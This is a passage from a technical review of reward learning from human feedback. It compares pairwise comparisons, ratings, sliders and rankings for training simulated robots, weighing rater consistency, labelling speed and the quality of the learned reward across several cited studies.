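The evidence for faster learning is the validation likelihood, the probability that the learned reward gives to held-out answers. It was higher after slider training in both studies (p < 0.001). But in the main analysis, all the held-out answers were slider positions. A program trained on choices had learned little about how far each person tends to push a slider, so the test favoured the slider format.

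The slider made no clear difference to the robot's behaviour, which is a fairer test. Participants rated the behaviour slightly higher after using choices when the questions were random, and slightly higher after using the slider when the questions were informative. Wilde and colleagues suggest that the task may have been too simple to show a difference between the formats. This fits the simulation, where choices already led to nearly perfect driving.

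The participants' slider positions were also noisy. Wilde and colleagues used pilot trials to set the standard deviation of the noise at 0.35, compared with 0.1 in the simulation. With that much noise, someone who should put the slider at 0.4 would miss by more than 0.35 about a third of the time. The slider moved in steps of 0.1, much smaller than the noise, so neighbouring positions meant almost the same thing. The researchers take the high noise as a sign that their model of users may be inaccurate.

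### Rankings from a vision-language model

A 2026 study compared rankings and pairs directly, but with an AI model as the rater. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, used GPT-5.6 Luna, a vision-language model from OpenAI, to judge single images of a simulated robot arm. It ordered two to five images by how close the arm was to finishing its task. Every format in the table used four queries per round of training, and each figure is the average success rate over five runs:

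| Images per query | How the program fits the answers | Open a drawer | Close a door | Press a button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Bradley-Terry | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| 3 | Plackett-Luce | 74% | 40% | 22% |
| 3 | Split pairs | 83% | 44% | 36% |
| 4 | Plackett-Luce | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| 4 | Split pairs | 84% | 52% | 45% |
| 5 | Plackett-Luce | 81% | 54% | 26% |
| 5 | Split pairs | 89% | 47% | 7% |

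The researchers compared Plackett-Luce with split pairs for each task and ranking length, and found no significant difference after correcting for the number of tests. The largest gap, 26% against 7% success at pressing a button when each ranking had five images, had a p-value of 0.045 before the correction and 0.405 after it. Five runs can miss a real difference, since success often varied from 0% to 100% between runs of the same method. Still, rankings of five images, which contain ten pairs each, didn't consistently beat single-pair queries.

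The choice of images may matter more than the format. In a small additional test on the drawer task, the program requested only one ranking of three images per round. Success averaged 27% over three runs with random images and 93% with images from different stages of the task. Random images can easily include several that look nearly alike, and the program learns little from their order.

These results don't show which format suits human raters. The model judged still images, so it never had to remember one movement while watching the next. As Katkuri and colleagues point out, it can also rank thousands of sets without getting tired. Its instructions required a complete order even when the differences were subtle. The researchers can count a ranking of five images as one query, the same as a pair, but ranking five clips is more work for a person than comparing two.

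### More information, more to remember

How much extra work ranking takes depends on whether watching the clips or judging them takes more effort. A rater who compares A with B and then C with D watches four clips and gives at most 2 bits of information. If she ranks the same four clips, she gives up to 4.6 bits, and she doesn't need to rewatch any if she remembers them well. But putting them in order can take five comparisons in her head. For the same amount of information, ranking therefore saves watching but hardly any judging, and it saves nothing if she has to replay the clips.

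Memory also limits the length of a ranking. Zhu and colleagues cite advice from decision research to rank no more than seven options, though that advice wasn't about moving clips. People can rank six clips at a time. In *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (2021), 13 two-person teams each completed 40 rankings of six clips of a Fetch robot. The study compared rules for choosing the clips, so it doesn't show that ranking six was a better use of the teams' time than comparing pairs.

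Root comparison avoids most of the memory problem, because the rater sees two clips at a time and already knows one of them. The slider also needs just two clips and was only slightly harder to use, but people positioned it too imprecisely to use most of the detail it allows.

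## Do people compare more consistently and faster than they rate?

Researchers often justify using comparisons by saying that people find comparing easier than scoring. Metz and colleagues reasonably call this an assumption. "Easier" could mean that raters contradict themselves less, finish sooner or feel less tired, and a format may do well on one of these and badly on another.

### How to measure a rater

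The simplest test of consistency is to show a rater the same pair twice, some time apart, and see whether she gives the same answer. The result depends heavily on which pairs are repeated. Suppose she follows the Bradley-Terry model and doesn't remember her first answer. She picks Walker clip A over B 88% of the time, so her two answers match 79% of the time (0.88² + 0.12²). They match 99% of the time for A and D, but barely more than half the time for B and C. A rater who always presses the left key also gives the same answer every time, if the program keeps the clips on the same sides.

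Researchers can also check whether different raters agree, but some agreement comes from chance. If two raters each call a random 90% of clips bad, they will agree on 82% of them on average. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance. For numerical ratings, researchers can use the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation that comes from real differences between the items rather than from the raters. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) reports it for people who rated chatbot answers from 1 to 100. It was 0.24 for one person's ratings of written answers and 0.31 for spoken ones. Averaging the ratings of about nine people raised it to 0.74 and 0.81. Ratings of robot clips may be more or less reliable, but a single person's scores can clearly be very noisy.

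On benchmark tasks, researchers can check whether the rater prefers the clip with the higher true return, but counting every mismatch as a mistake is too strict. In the human study in *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips with the returns shown on screen. For some pairs, most of them chose the clip with the lower return anyway, because a clip can look clumsy and still earn a high return.

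Researchers usually measure speed in seconds per label, which counts comparing two clips as one unit of work, the same as rating one clip. They measure workload with questionnaires such as the NASA Task Load Index.

The consistency of the two formats is hard to compare directly, since it is easier to repeat one of two answers than one of ten. One solution is to turn the ratings into comparisons, where the item with the higher rating wins and a tie counts as half an error. But this is unfair to coarse scales. A rater who sorts clips perfectly into two equally large classes will give equal ratings to half of all random pairs, so she gets an error rate of 25% without making a mistake.

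### The case for comparing

Christiano and colleagues wrote that they used comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to compare consistently than to score consistently. They thought this was especially true of the simulated robots and of new behaviours such as the backflip. They published no measurement to support either claim, and their test of learning from scores used an oracle instead of people.

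Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) measured both formats in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, although none of their seven tasks was a control task. They ran each task with 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay, and randomly gave each person one of two versions. In one version, workers typed a number for each item, such as the percentage of a box that a circle filled. In the other, they saw the items in pairs and picked the one with the larger value. The researchers then turned the typed numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was larger.

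A follow-up paper, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), revises the results. The table gives the original figures and, where they changed, the revised ones. The times are medians for the whole task.

| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Time, comparing | Time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18%, later 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
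| Distances between cities | 17% | 46%, later 20% | 84 s | 305 s, later 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes in paragraphs | 40% | 46%, later 42% | 144 s, later 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31%, later 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29%, later 44% | 31%, later 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Relevance of images to a search | 22%, later 31% | 27%, later 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

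Taglines and images have no correct answers, so for those two tasks the error is the share of answers that conflicted with each other.

In the 2014 figures, comparing was faster and more accurate than scoring on every task. The revision kept the speed advantage but shrank some of the accuracy gaps and put scoring slightly ahead for taglines. The revised table's standard deviations allow a rough check of the accuracy gaps on the five tasks with correct answers. If 50 people did each version and every item appeared in one pair, only the gaps for circles and piano notes are more than twice their standard error.

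Still, asking people to estimate the areas of two circles produced almost three times as many errors as asking them which circle was larger. If people compared circles by first estimating each area, both methods should have produced the same number of errors. Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't compare by scoring first. Presumably they compare the circles directly.

Fewer errors per answer don't guarantee a better final estimate, because a number can contain more information than a choice. For three of the tasks, Shah and colleagues repeatedly drew five workers from each version and estimated the true values from their answers. The comparisons gave a better ordering on all three. For spelling mistakes, where the formats had similar error rates, the estimated values were about equally accurate. (The result for distances is doubtful, because the very poor ordering from scores fits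 the original error rate of 46% much better than the revised 20%.)

They also proved that, under simple models of human error, estimates from both formats improve at the same rate as the number of answers grows. So the better format depends on how noisy each kind of answer is and how widely the items differ, but not on the number of labels. They suggest measuring the noise before choosing a format, by collecting a few answers in each on items with known values.

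### Did both versions ask for the same number of answers?

Workers who compared items in Shah and colleagues' experiments probably gave fewer answers than workers who scored them. Both versions of a task contained the same items, shown singly for scoring and in pairs for comparison. If each item appeared in only one pair, a worker who scored 20 images gave 20 answers, and a worker who compared them gave ten. Shah and colleagues don't state the number of comparisons. They mention that the comparisons of photographs didn't link all ten people together, which is consistent with five separate pairs but doesn't prove it.

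On this assumption, ten comparisons in 105 seconds works out to 10.5 seconds for each choice between two images, and 20 scores in 185 seconds works out to 9.3 seconds for each score. Across all seven tasks, using the later times, each comparison took between 0.9 and 1.5 times as long as each score. Workers would therefore have finished the comparison version sooner mainly because it had half as many questions.

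Workers finished the full set of items sooner by comparing than by rating. If they saw each item in several pairs, comparing was also faster per answer.

### Twenty people try both formats

White and colleagues tested comparisons and ratings on control tasks with 20 people who had no experience of the simulated robots. Seven worked with Cheetah, seven with the snake-like Swimmer, and six with Hopper, which they had to teach to do a backflip. Before starting, participants watched sample videos of good and bad behaviour and could practise if they asked to.

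Each participant then spent 30 minutes rating clips and 30 minutes comparing them, in random order, with a ten-minute break in between. The clips lasted one to two seconds. The ratings had only two classes, such as "good" and "bad". The agent learned from the labels while the participant worked and kept training afterwards.

People rated clips faster than they compared them on all three tasks, averaging 14.03 ratings or 8.7 comparisons per minute (4.3 seconds per rating and 6.9 per comparison). The gap was widest on Cheetah, where a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating. White and colleagues attribute this mainly to pairs of clips that looked very similar.

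But 8.7 comparisons involve 17.4 clips, so participants overall judged about a quarter more clips per minute when comparing than when rating. The exception was Cheetah, where a comparison took longer than two ratings. Which format was faster depends on whether a project needs more labels or more clips judged.

Participants also answered four questions about each format: how demanding it was, how successful they felt, how hard they worked, and how discouraged or stressed they were. They then compared the formats directly. They found comparing more demanding and more discouraging than rating, and felt they had done better with ratings, but they liked both formats equally. One person preferred comparing because it was more of a challenge. White and colleagues give no significance tests for these answers, so they show little more than a tendency among 20 people.

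White and colleagues report that agents trained on ratings did at least as well as those trained on comparisons. On Cheetah the averages were similar. One participant's ratings produced an agent with a final reward below −10, while every other run ended above zero and usually above 20. The researchers suspect that some participants misunderstood the task, so they also averaged the results of only the best three, and ratings then did better on both Cheetah and Swimmer. This is weak evidence, because they picked the best runs after seeing the results.

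One of the researchers also labelled clips for Cheetah and Swimmer, with one run per format, and ratings again gave the better agent. Hopper learned to do a backflip from both formats. There is no true reward for a backflip to check the results against, but White and colleagues thought the best one from ratings looked closer to what they wanted. They don't describe any blind judging.

White and colleagues didn't measure whether people's ratings or comparisons were consistent, and they leave that question to future work. Their results are evidence about speed and effort, but they don't test the claim that comparisons are more consistent.

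### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how the studies count comparisons. If Shah and colleagues showed each item in only one pair, a comparison usually took somewhat longer than a score in their study too. White and colleagues found that a comparison took 1.6 times as long as a score, only a little above the range of 0.9 to 1.5 for the online tasks.

The remaining difference probably comes from the time it takes to watch clips. A worker can take in two circles at a glance, but a clip takes time to play, and following two robots at once is hard. In White and colleagues' study, a comparison took 2.6 seconds longer than a rating, roughly the time needed to watch a second clip of one to two seconds and perhaps look back at the first.

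Broukhim and colleagues found a similar slowdown with speech, where participants had to play each answer to the end at least once. Judging a pair of spoken answers took 136 seconds on average, compared with 79 seconds for the same answers in writing. Some of the extra time went on rating the sound quality, which only the listeners had to do. Despite the difference in time, participants found the two tasks about equally difficult.

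The scales were also very different. Rating a clip good or bad requires only one boundary, whereas saying that a circle fills 37% of a box requires choosing 37 over 36 or 38, and the extra precision may be mostly guesswork. Someone who finds a two-class rating easier than a comparison might well find a score out of 100 harder than a comparison.

Some evidence from robot clips suggests that fine scales take more effort. In slider experiments by Wilde and colleagues, participants found the slider harder than a simple choice. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) describes the difference as small but consistent (p < 0.01). Both formats showed two clips, so the result is about the scale rather than comparison itself.

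The choice of clips also affects which format is faster. Two clips that look alike are hard to compare, however good or bad they are, whereas a rating should be hard when the clip is near the boundary between classes, whatever the rater has just seen. If a program picks many near-identical pairs, comparisons will therefore be slower, but rating the same clips could be quick if most of them are plainly bad.

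Practice and clear instructions may affect speed as much as the format does. The paid raters of Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds per comparison, or 12 to 20 comparisons a minute, with clips of the same length as White and colleagues used. They compared clips faster than White and colleagues' participants did, and about as fast as those participants rated them. The paid raters also labelled hundreds or thousands of pairs per task and had a written rule for choosing.

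### Newer studies with people

Human studies from 2025 and 2026 haven't settled whether comparing is faster and more consistent than rating, mostly because they leave out either comparisons or ratings. Kharyal and colleagues, for example, reported low workload scores, but their participants only gave ratings.

*Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026) comes closer to a direct test. Ten adults with partial or complete paralysis watched videos of a robot fetching things in a kitchen, then gave their preferences through a questionnaire, pairwise comparisons and comments in their own words, in varying order. The questionnaire took 4 minutes and 10 seconds on average. Participants completed only about 41 of the 153 comparisons before the researchers stopped them after 30 minutes. That is about 44 seconds per comparison, far slower than in the other studies.

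In the questionnaire, participants set the robot's speed, its distance from them and how often it should notify them. They didn't rate clips, so this result doesn't show that rating is better than comparing. Choosing settings directly only works if the designer already knows which ones matter, and three settings can't define a behavior like "good walking". Participants also had to compare every possible pair, whereas a reward-learning program would use only a selection. The study does show how tiring a long series of comparisons can be for people with severe physical impairments. One participant was so worn out that the researchers thought the fatigue had raised the effort and frustration scores for the next method.

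For control tasks, the claim that people compare more consistently than they rate still rests on the remark by Christiano and colleagues. It is plausible, and the results with circles support it, but the circles were still, unlike the clips in control tasks. A fair test would show the same people the same clips in both formats, repeat some of the clips, and use enough rating classes that ties don't decide the result.

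### What a better interface changes

Consistency also depends on what the rater sees on screen. In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) first watched 12 people compare 36 pairs of clips of a robot arm moving a can from a table to a bin. The participants had trouble deciding what to look for. One initially thought knocking the can over was a serious fault, but changed his priorities after seeing the robot knock a can down and still pick it up. Another missed a small collision with the table, and a third called the work "incredibly tedious".

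Comparisons don't fully protect a study from changing standards, because a rater may weigh safety against speed differently in the fiftieth pair than in the first.

Lyu and colleagues built an interface to help with these problems. Its buttons jump to important moments, such as a collision or the point where the robot lets go of the can. Charts show how unusual a clip is, for instance in the length of the robot's path. The program starts with pairs that differ clearly and moves on to similar ones. It occasionally repeats an earlier pair, then displays praise if the rater gives the same answer or a suggestion to take a break if she doesn't.

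They tested it on 42 people, half of whom used a plain interface with two videos side by side. Everyone labelled 105 pairs and ten repeats:

| | Plain interface | FARPLS |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer on repeated pairs | 79% | 89% |
| Total labelling time | 1,350 s | 1,877 s |
| Mental load (1 to 7) | 3.28 | 3.00 |
| Confidence in own labels (1 to 7) | 4.81 | 5.29 |
| Boredom (1 to 7) | 4.95 | 4.19 |

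The differences in consistency, time and boredom were statistically significant, but those in mental load and confidence were not. Relying on questionnaires alone is risky, because people felt about as sure of their labels with the plain interface even though they contradicted themselves almost twice as often.

Some of the gain in consistency may have come from easier repeats. The program drew each repeat from the pairs the person had already labelled, and with FARPLS the pairs that differed most came early. The messages may also have made people try harder. Lyu and colleagues tested all the features together, so nobody knows which ones helped.

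*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an interface designed for speed. The program clusters similar clips, and the rater picks two groups and says which is better. If the larger group has six clips, the program turns that one answer into six comparisons. Ten people who work with reinforcement learning used the interface on Hopper for 21 minutes and ordinary pairs for another 21. The group interface produced 86.7% more comparisons in the same time, but this overstates the increase in judgements, because one answer can count as several comparisons, as it does when a ranking is split into pairs. Measured against the true reward, 10.8% of the group interface's comparisons were wrong, compared with 12.8% for ordinary pairs. But the participants found the group interface harder to use, and one called the ordinary version "less cognitively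 demanding".

FARPLS instead makes each answer slower but more reliable. People spent about 16 seconds per pair with it and 12 seconds without it. A rough estimate, which ignores ties and assumes that all pairs were equally hard, suggests that the added reliability about makes up for the added time. Under those assumptions, a person who repeats 79% of their answers gives their usual preference 88% of the time, and one who repeats 89% gives it 94% of the time. Each label from the second person carries about 1.4 times as much information about what the rater usually prefers, and labels took 1.4 times as long to collect with FARPLS.

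## Which format gives the better reward for the same effort?

The best format is the one that produces the best reward for the same effort, which can't be judged from speed or consistency alone. A label that takes longer to collect can still be worth the time if the program learns more from it. Researchers have measured effort in different ways.

### Labels, clips or minutes

The participants in the human study by White and colleagues gave about 14 ratings or 8.7 comparisons per minute. At those speeds, three budgets that sound alike buy different amounts of feedback:

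| Budget | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 labels | 1,000 clips, 71 minutes | 2,000 clips, 115 minutes |
| 1,000 clips watched | 1,000 labels, 71 minutes | 500 labels, 57 minutes |
| One hour | 842 labels, 842 clips | 522 labels, 1,044 clips |

If both formats get the same number of labels, comparisons have an advantage because the rater watches twice as many clips and works about 60% longer. Ratings have the advantage when the number of clips is equal, because each rating needs only one clip. Rater time is closest to what a project pays for, but it depends on who does the work. Christiano and colleagues' paid raters compared clips faster than these participants did, but nobody measured how fast they would have rated single clips.

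Experiments with a synthetic oracle usually measure effort by the number of labels, since labeling requires no time to view clips or respond. White and colleagues gave people equal time for each format, which is a fairer way to compare them.

Computing also adds to the cost. Christiano and colleagues estimated in 2017 that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for one training run cost about $25. At those prices, a format that saves an hour of labelling but needs one extra training run costs more overall.

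### Both formats improve at the same rate

Shah and colleagues asked which format gives better estimates from the same number of labels. Their theorem covers any items with a numerical quality, which could include clips. Suppose there are d clips and n labels.

A rating is the clip's true quality plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation s. For a comparison, the rater perceives the difference in quality between two clips, plus noise with standard deviation t, and picks the clip that seems better. This is the Thurstone model, which is very similar to Bradley-Terry but uses the normal curve instead of the logistic curve. The rater rates every clip equally often, or compares every pair equally often.

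The theorem concerns the average squared error per clip that the best possible estimator can guarantee, whatever the true qualities are. For ratings, this is

error = s² × d / n

The formula is the rule for the error of an average. With 20 clips and 200 ratings, each clip gets ten ratings, and averaging them divides the squared error by ten. If s is 1, the squared error is 0.1.

For comparisons, Shah and colleagues could prove only a lower and an upper limit, and only when n is large enough:

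0.0008 × κ × t² × d / n ≤ error ≤ (5 / κ²) × t² × d / n

Here κ = p × (1 − p), where p is the chance that the rater picks the better clip when the two differ in quality as much as the task allows. If quality ranges from −B to B, the largest gap is 2B, and p is the cumulative normal distribution evaluated at 2B / t. When p is close to 1, κ is very small and the upper limit is very large, because the size of the gap can be estimated only from the rater's mistakes.

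Both formulas are proportional to d / n, the number of clips divided by the number of labels. Doubling the labels halves the error for ratings and both limits for comparisons. So a large project has no general reason to prefer a different format from a small one.

In the data that Shah and colleagues collected online, the better format can still depend on whether the budget is measured in workers or in time. With five workers per format, the estimates of spelling mistakes were about equally accurate, with an average squared error of 0.350 for scores and 0.358 for comparisons. But even by the revised times, eight people could have compared the paragraphs in the time that five needed to score them. If the error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, eight workers would have reduced the error for comparisons to about 0.22, well below the error for scores.

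### How much noise is too much?

The theorem is much less helpful for finding where one format overtakes the other. If qualities lie between −1 and 1 and the comparison noise t is 1, the rater picks the best clip over the worst 97.7% of the time, and κ is 0.022. The upper limit for comparisons is then about 10,100 × d / n, which is more than 500 million times the lower limit of about 0.000018 × d / n.

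With these numbers, the theorem guarantees that comparisons are better only if the noise in a rating is above 100, which would make ratings on a scale from −1 to 1 worthless. It guarantees that ratings are better only if their noise is below 0.0042, which no person could manage. Realistic noise levels lie in between, where the theorem guarantees neither. Even in the most favourable case, with κ at its maximum of 0.25, the noise in a rating has to be nine times the noise in a comparison before the theorem guarantees that comparisons are better.

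The true factor is far smaller than the proof allows. In simulations with B and t both equal to 1, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* reports factors between 0 and 9. The paper leaves the exact boundary between the two formats to future work.

A rough boundary is possible for one simple case. If the clips are close in quality relative to the noise, and there are many labels for every pair, the standard large-sample formula puts the error for comparisons at about 0.79 × t² × d / n. Comparisons then win under these conditions:

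| Budget held equal | Comparisons win if their noise is below |
|---|---|
| Labels | 1.13 times the noise in a rating |
| Minutes, at the speeds in the human study | 0.89 times |
| Clips watched | 0.80 times |

If comparisons and ratings are equally noisy, comparisons give a better reward for the same number of labels but a worse one for the same labeling time or number of clips. To match ratings on time or clips, comparisons must be less noisy than ratings, and even less noisy when the clips differ more widely.

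If a rater compared two clips by rating each in her head and picking the higher number, the noise from both ratings would enter the comparison. Then t would be 1.41 times s, and comparisons would do worse than ratings under all three budgets. Comparisons can therefore be better only if people judge the difference directly, as they seem to do with circles.

Shah and colleagues recommend measuring noise in a pilot. For Walker, the pilot could use clips A and B, whose returns differ by 2. If raters pick A 84% of the time, t is about 2. If their ratings, converted into units of return, also typically miss the true return by 2, the two formats are equally noisy and the table applies. The conversion requires known returns, so a designer without a reward function would need to run the pilot on a similar task that has one.

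The pilot would also have to last long enough to detect drift in raters' standards. The theorem makes ratings look better than they are because it assumes that their errors are independent and average out, but errors from a steady drift don't average out.

### The same number of comparisons, spent on different pairs

The theorem also assumes that the rater compares every possible pair, which takes at least 4,950 comparisons for 100 clips. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* shows that comparing every clip with one reference clip is as good as comparing all pairs, up to a constant factor. Comparing each clip only with the next one in a chain is much worse, because small errors add up along the chain and make the worst-case error grow faster by at least a factor of d. Two groups of clips joined by a single comparison have the same weakness.

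The researchers tested five layouts on people, with 140 workers for each of three tasks, including guessing ages from photographs. The results mostly followed the theory. Comparing all pairs did best and the chain did worst.

Hwang and colleagues' sequential scheme builds such a chain, while their root scheme compares each new clip with the current favourite. This may partly explain why root comparison did better in their simulations, although the theory assumes that the researcher fixes the pairs in advance, and in the root scheme the favourite changes as comparisons are made.

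Most control experiments use fresh clips for every comparison and rely on the reward model to link them. A theorem about separate items can't predict how well a neural network links clips, so the only evidence comes from experiments. Nearly all the experiments that compare formats get their labels from an oracle.

### More information, worse agents

On the simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues got much better results from comparisons than from regression on exact returns. Both methods used 700 labels from an oracle on these tasks, with five runs per task. On the Atari games, both used 5,500 labels, with three runs per game.

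The result on the robots is surprising, because the program could have turned 700 returns into 244,650 error-free comparisons. (If each return counted as one label, the program that learned from comparisons also saw twice as many clips, but that would hardly make up for the difference in detail.)

Christiano and colleagues blame the varying size of the returns. Suppose clip D had a disastrous return of −96 while A, B and C kept their returns of 4, 2 and 1.8. If the model starts by predicting 0 for all four, D accounts for 99.7% of the total squared error. Training then concentrates on fitting D's return, and the difference between a good stride and a shuffle has little effect. With comparisons, the pairs that include D add almost nothing to the loss once the model ranks D clearly last, so training can focus on the other pairs.

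The Atari results fit this explanation. The researchers clipped the Atari rewards, so the program in effect predicted only whether a reward was positive or negative. The two versions still differed a lot on individual games, but neither was consistently better. Clipping wouldn't suit the robot tasks, because the relative size of their rewards matters.

### Ratings and comparisons on Walker and Quadruped

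White and colleagues compared their rating method with learning from comparisons on two simulated tasks, Walker and the four-legged Quadruped. The oracle labeled clips of 50 time steps, giving each method 1,000 labels on Walker and 2,000 on Quadruped. The researchers ran each version ten times. Because each comparison covers two clips, the comparison agents learned from twice as many clips as the rating agents.

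Ratings still beat comparisons with five or six classes on Walker and with two or three classes on Quadruped. But a designer has to choose the number of classes before seeing the results, and the paper doesn't report any number that beat comparisons on both tasks. The results therefore show only that ratings can beat comparisons with the right number of classes.

White and colleagues set the oracle's evenly spaced classes by dividing the largest possible range of returns for a clip into equal parts. If the range is 0 to 60 and there are six classes, every clip with a return below 10 gets the lowest rating, which could include everything an untrained robot does. An oracle that compares clips can still distinguish a return of 3 from a return of 4, so even spacing puts ratings at a disadvantage early in training.

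But the spacing the researchers suspect can't fully explain why extra classes made the results worse on Quadruped. With a range of 0 to 60, six classes have boundaries at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. These include the boundary for two classes (30) and both boundaries for three (20 and 40), so an error-free rating on six classes contains all the information in a rating on two or three. If six classes lead to a worse agent, the program must be using the extra detail badly.

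The program also chose clips differently for each format. It requested a rating for the clip whose predicted reward varied most across its reward models, and a comparison for the pair whose predicted winner varied most. Each rule suits its format, but the two agents learned from different behaviour, so the experiment compares two combinations of format, loss and selection rule.

### A contest on six tasks

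In the largest recent test, Kharyal and colleagues compared their rating method, R4, with the older rating method and three methods that learn from comparisons. Of those three, PEBBLE lets the agent explore before the first label arrives and reuses old experience whenever the reward model changes. SURF adds training pairs that it labels automatically. QPA picks clips that resemble what the agent is currently doing.

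All five methods had the same label budget, and a comparison of two clips counted as one label. As Kharyal and colleagues acknowledge, a person would have to assess twice as many clips for the comparison methods. The table gives the average return at the end of training over five runs:

| Task | R4 (ratings) | Older rating method | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 737 | 77 | 246 | 367 | 627 |
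| Walker, standing | 594 | 239 | 154 | 293 | 215 |
| Cheetah, running | 748 | 111 | 464 | 496 | 502 |
| Quadruped, walking | 501 | 438 | 107 | 142 | 59 |
| Quadruped, running | 451 | 467 | 215 | 120 | 63 |
| Humanoid, standing | 537 | 5 | 30 | 5 | 6 |

R4 had a higher average than every comparison method on all six tasks, and measuring effort in clips or minutes instead of labels would only have helped it. But the older rating method did worse than the best comparison method on four of the six tasks. On the walking task, the gap between the two rating methods is larger than the gap between R4 and any comparison method, so how a program learns from its labels can matter more than their format.

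The p-values for the final returns make the evidence look stronger than it is. They match a calculation with 50 results per method, but each method had only five runs, and results from the same run aren't independent. The tests on the whole learning curve match a calculation with five results per method. By the researchers' own threshold, R4 learned significantly faster in these tests than all three comparison methods on two tasks, Quadruped running and Humanoid standing. Kharyal and colleagues write that R4 learned significantly faster than all four rivals on three tasks, but their tables support this only for Humanoid.

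R4's oracle had far better-placed classes than the evenly spaced ones above. For walking, the first boundaries were at 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 80 and 100 on a scale up to 1,000, so half of the 16 classes covered the lowest tenth of the scale. For standing, the lowest class ran from 0 to 100, and several narrow classes lay between 130 and 170. On Humanoid, one boundary was at 0.01. Setting such boundaries requires knowing what returns a poor agent gets on each task. A rating on 16 classes can also carry up to 4 bits, against 1 bit for a comparison. To provide that much information, a person would have to tell all 16 classes apart reliably, and participants in the researchers' human study used only about six on average.

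The methods also differed in when they collected labels and how they chose clips. R4 collected more of its labels early in training. It drew a third of its clips from the 30% of recent episodes with the highest predicted returns and the rest from the other 70%. The comparison methods spread their labels evenly over training, and PEBBLE and SURF chose the pairs with the most uncertain predictions.

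Kharyal and colleagues checked whether this explained the result. When they gave the other methods R4's schedule, those methods performed about the same or worse. When they removed the schedule and the sampling rule from R4, it did about as well on two of three tasks. Selection is therefore unlikely to explain the whole lead, but how much it contributed on the third task is unclear.

The oracle in this experiment made no errors, so the results don't show whether R4 would still do better if people made more errors in rating than in comparing. The researchers did test R4 with wrong ratings, but only against the older rating method.

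### Ratings and comparisons from the same clips

Metz and colleagues fixed the clips in advance to remove differences in clip selection. For each of ten tasks, they collected 10,000 clips of up to 50 time steps from different stages of training four expert agents. Six tasks involved simulated robots that walk, run or swim, one involved a robot arm, and three involved driving. An oracle produced ratings and comparisons from the same pool of clips. The researchers fitted a reward model to each set of labels, trained an agent on it, and repeated the process with five sets of clips.

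Metz and colleagues also tested four other kinds of feedback, including demonstrations and descriptions of groups of similar moments. With error-free labels, several kinds led to competitive agents. Depending on the task, other kinds matched or outperformed comparisons, and descriptions generally did best. On some tasks, such as Swimmer and Ant, agents trained with any kind of feedback did much worse than agents trained with the true reward. They conclude that their results challenge the assumption that comparisons are superior.

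Plain regression on ratings worked much better here than regression on exact returns did for Christiano and colleagues, probably in part because ratings vary less. The oracle's classes also had equal widths, as regression assumes, which favors ratings. The researchers helped comparisons somewhat too, by dropping pairs whose returns differed by less than a tenth of the standard deviation.

Every format had a large label budget. At the speeds in the human study by White and colleagues, a person would take about 12 hours to give 10,000 ratings and about 19 hours to make 10,000 comparisons. With so many error-free labels, even a format that wastes information may provide enough. The formats could differ more with the 700 labels that Christiano and colleagues used on the robots.

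Metz and colleagues then added errors to the feedback. For ratings, they added normally distributed noise and kept the result between 1 and 10. For comparisons, they added noise to the returns before the oracle picked the higher one, which mostly changed the answers for pairs with similar returns. More noise generally lowered the correlation between the learned reward and the true one, and the drop was larger for ratings and comparisons than for descriptions.

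This is a sensible way to treat all formats alike, but it assumes that people compare two clips as the simulated rater does, by forming a noisy estimate of each and picking the higher one. Shah and colleagues found evidence against this. If people judge the difference between two clips more accurately than they judge either clip, the experiment leaves out the main advantage of comparisons.

### A better reward or a better agent?

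The experiments mostly measure a learned reward by how well an agent trained on it performs. Checking how closely the learned reward agrees with the true one would be quicker, but the best format can differ between the two tests.

Metz and colleagues found only a weak relationship between how well a learned reward correlated with the true reward and how well the agent trained on it performed. On Ant, the correlation was high, yet the agents did poorly. Some agents came close to the expert on Humanoid, even though the correlation there was lower. Part of the reason may be that the researchers measured the correlation on clips like those in the training data, whereas an agent in training can behave in ways that no label covers.

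Kharyal and colleagues report a similar result. They measured how well each learned reward ranked behaviour, on a scale where 1 means the same order as the true reward and −1 means the reverse order. On Cheetah, PEBBLE's reward scored 0.88 and R4's scored 0.60, but the PEBBLE agents earned 464 and the R4 agents earned 748. On Walker and Humanoid, R4's reward ranked behaviour better and its agents also performed better.

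A learned reward can be more useful than the true one. Christiano and colleagues trained agents on a reward learned from 1,400 oracle labels, and these agents did slightly better on the robot tasks than agents trained on the true reward. The researchers suggest that the reward model had learned to reward behaviour that usually comes before success, which gives the agent earlier guidance. A format that reproduces the true reward less exactly could therefore produce the better agent, and a pilot that measures only label noise would not show this.

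### Splitting the effort

A project can divide its effort between formats. White and colleagues suggest starting with ratings, so that the program quickly learns what is good and bad overall, and then using comparisons to separate clips with the same rating. They left this for future work.

Metz and colleagues tried a simpler combination, averaging the rewards learned from all six kinds of feedback. On Half Cheetah, the average did as well as the best single kind. On Walker, it did no better than a typical single kind, and sometimes worse, even though it used six sets of labels. Weighting each reward model by its certainty didn't solve the problem. Their early tests suggest that a few well-chosen kinds of feedback work better than all six together.

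## What happens to raters and learned rewards as clips get longer?

Every feedback format requires choosing a clip length. A clip of Walker could be one still image, a second or two of walking, or a whole episode. Longer clips take longer to judge but give the rater and the reward model more information.

### The shortest clip worth watching

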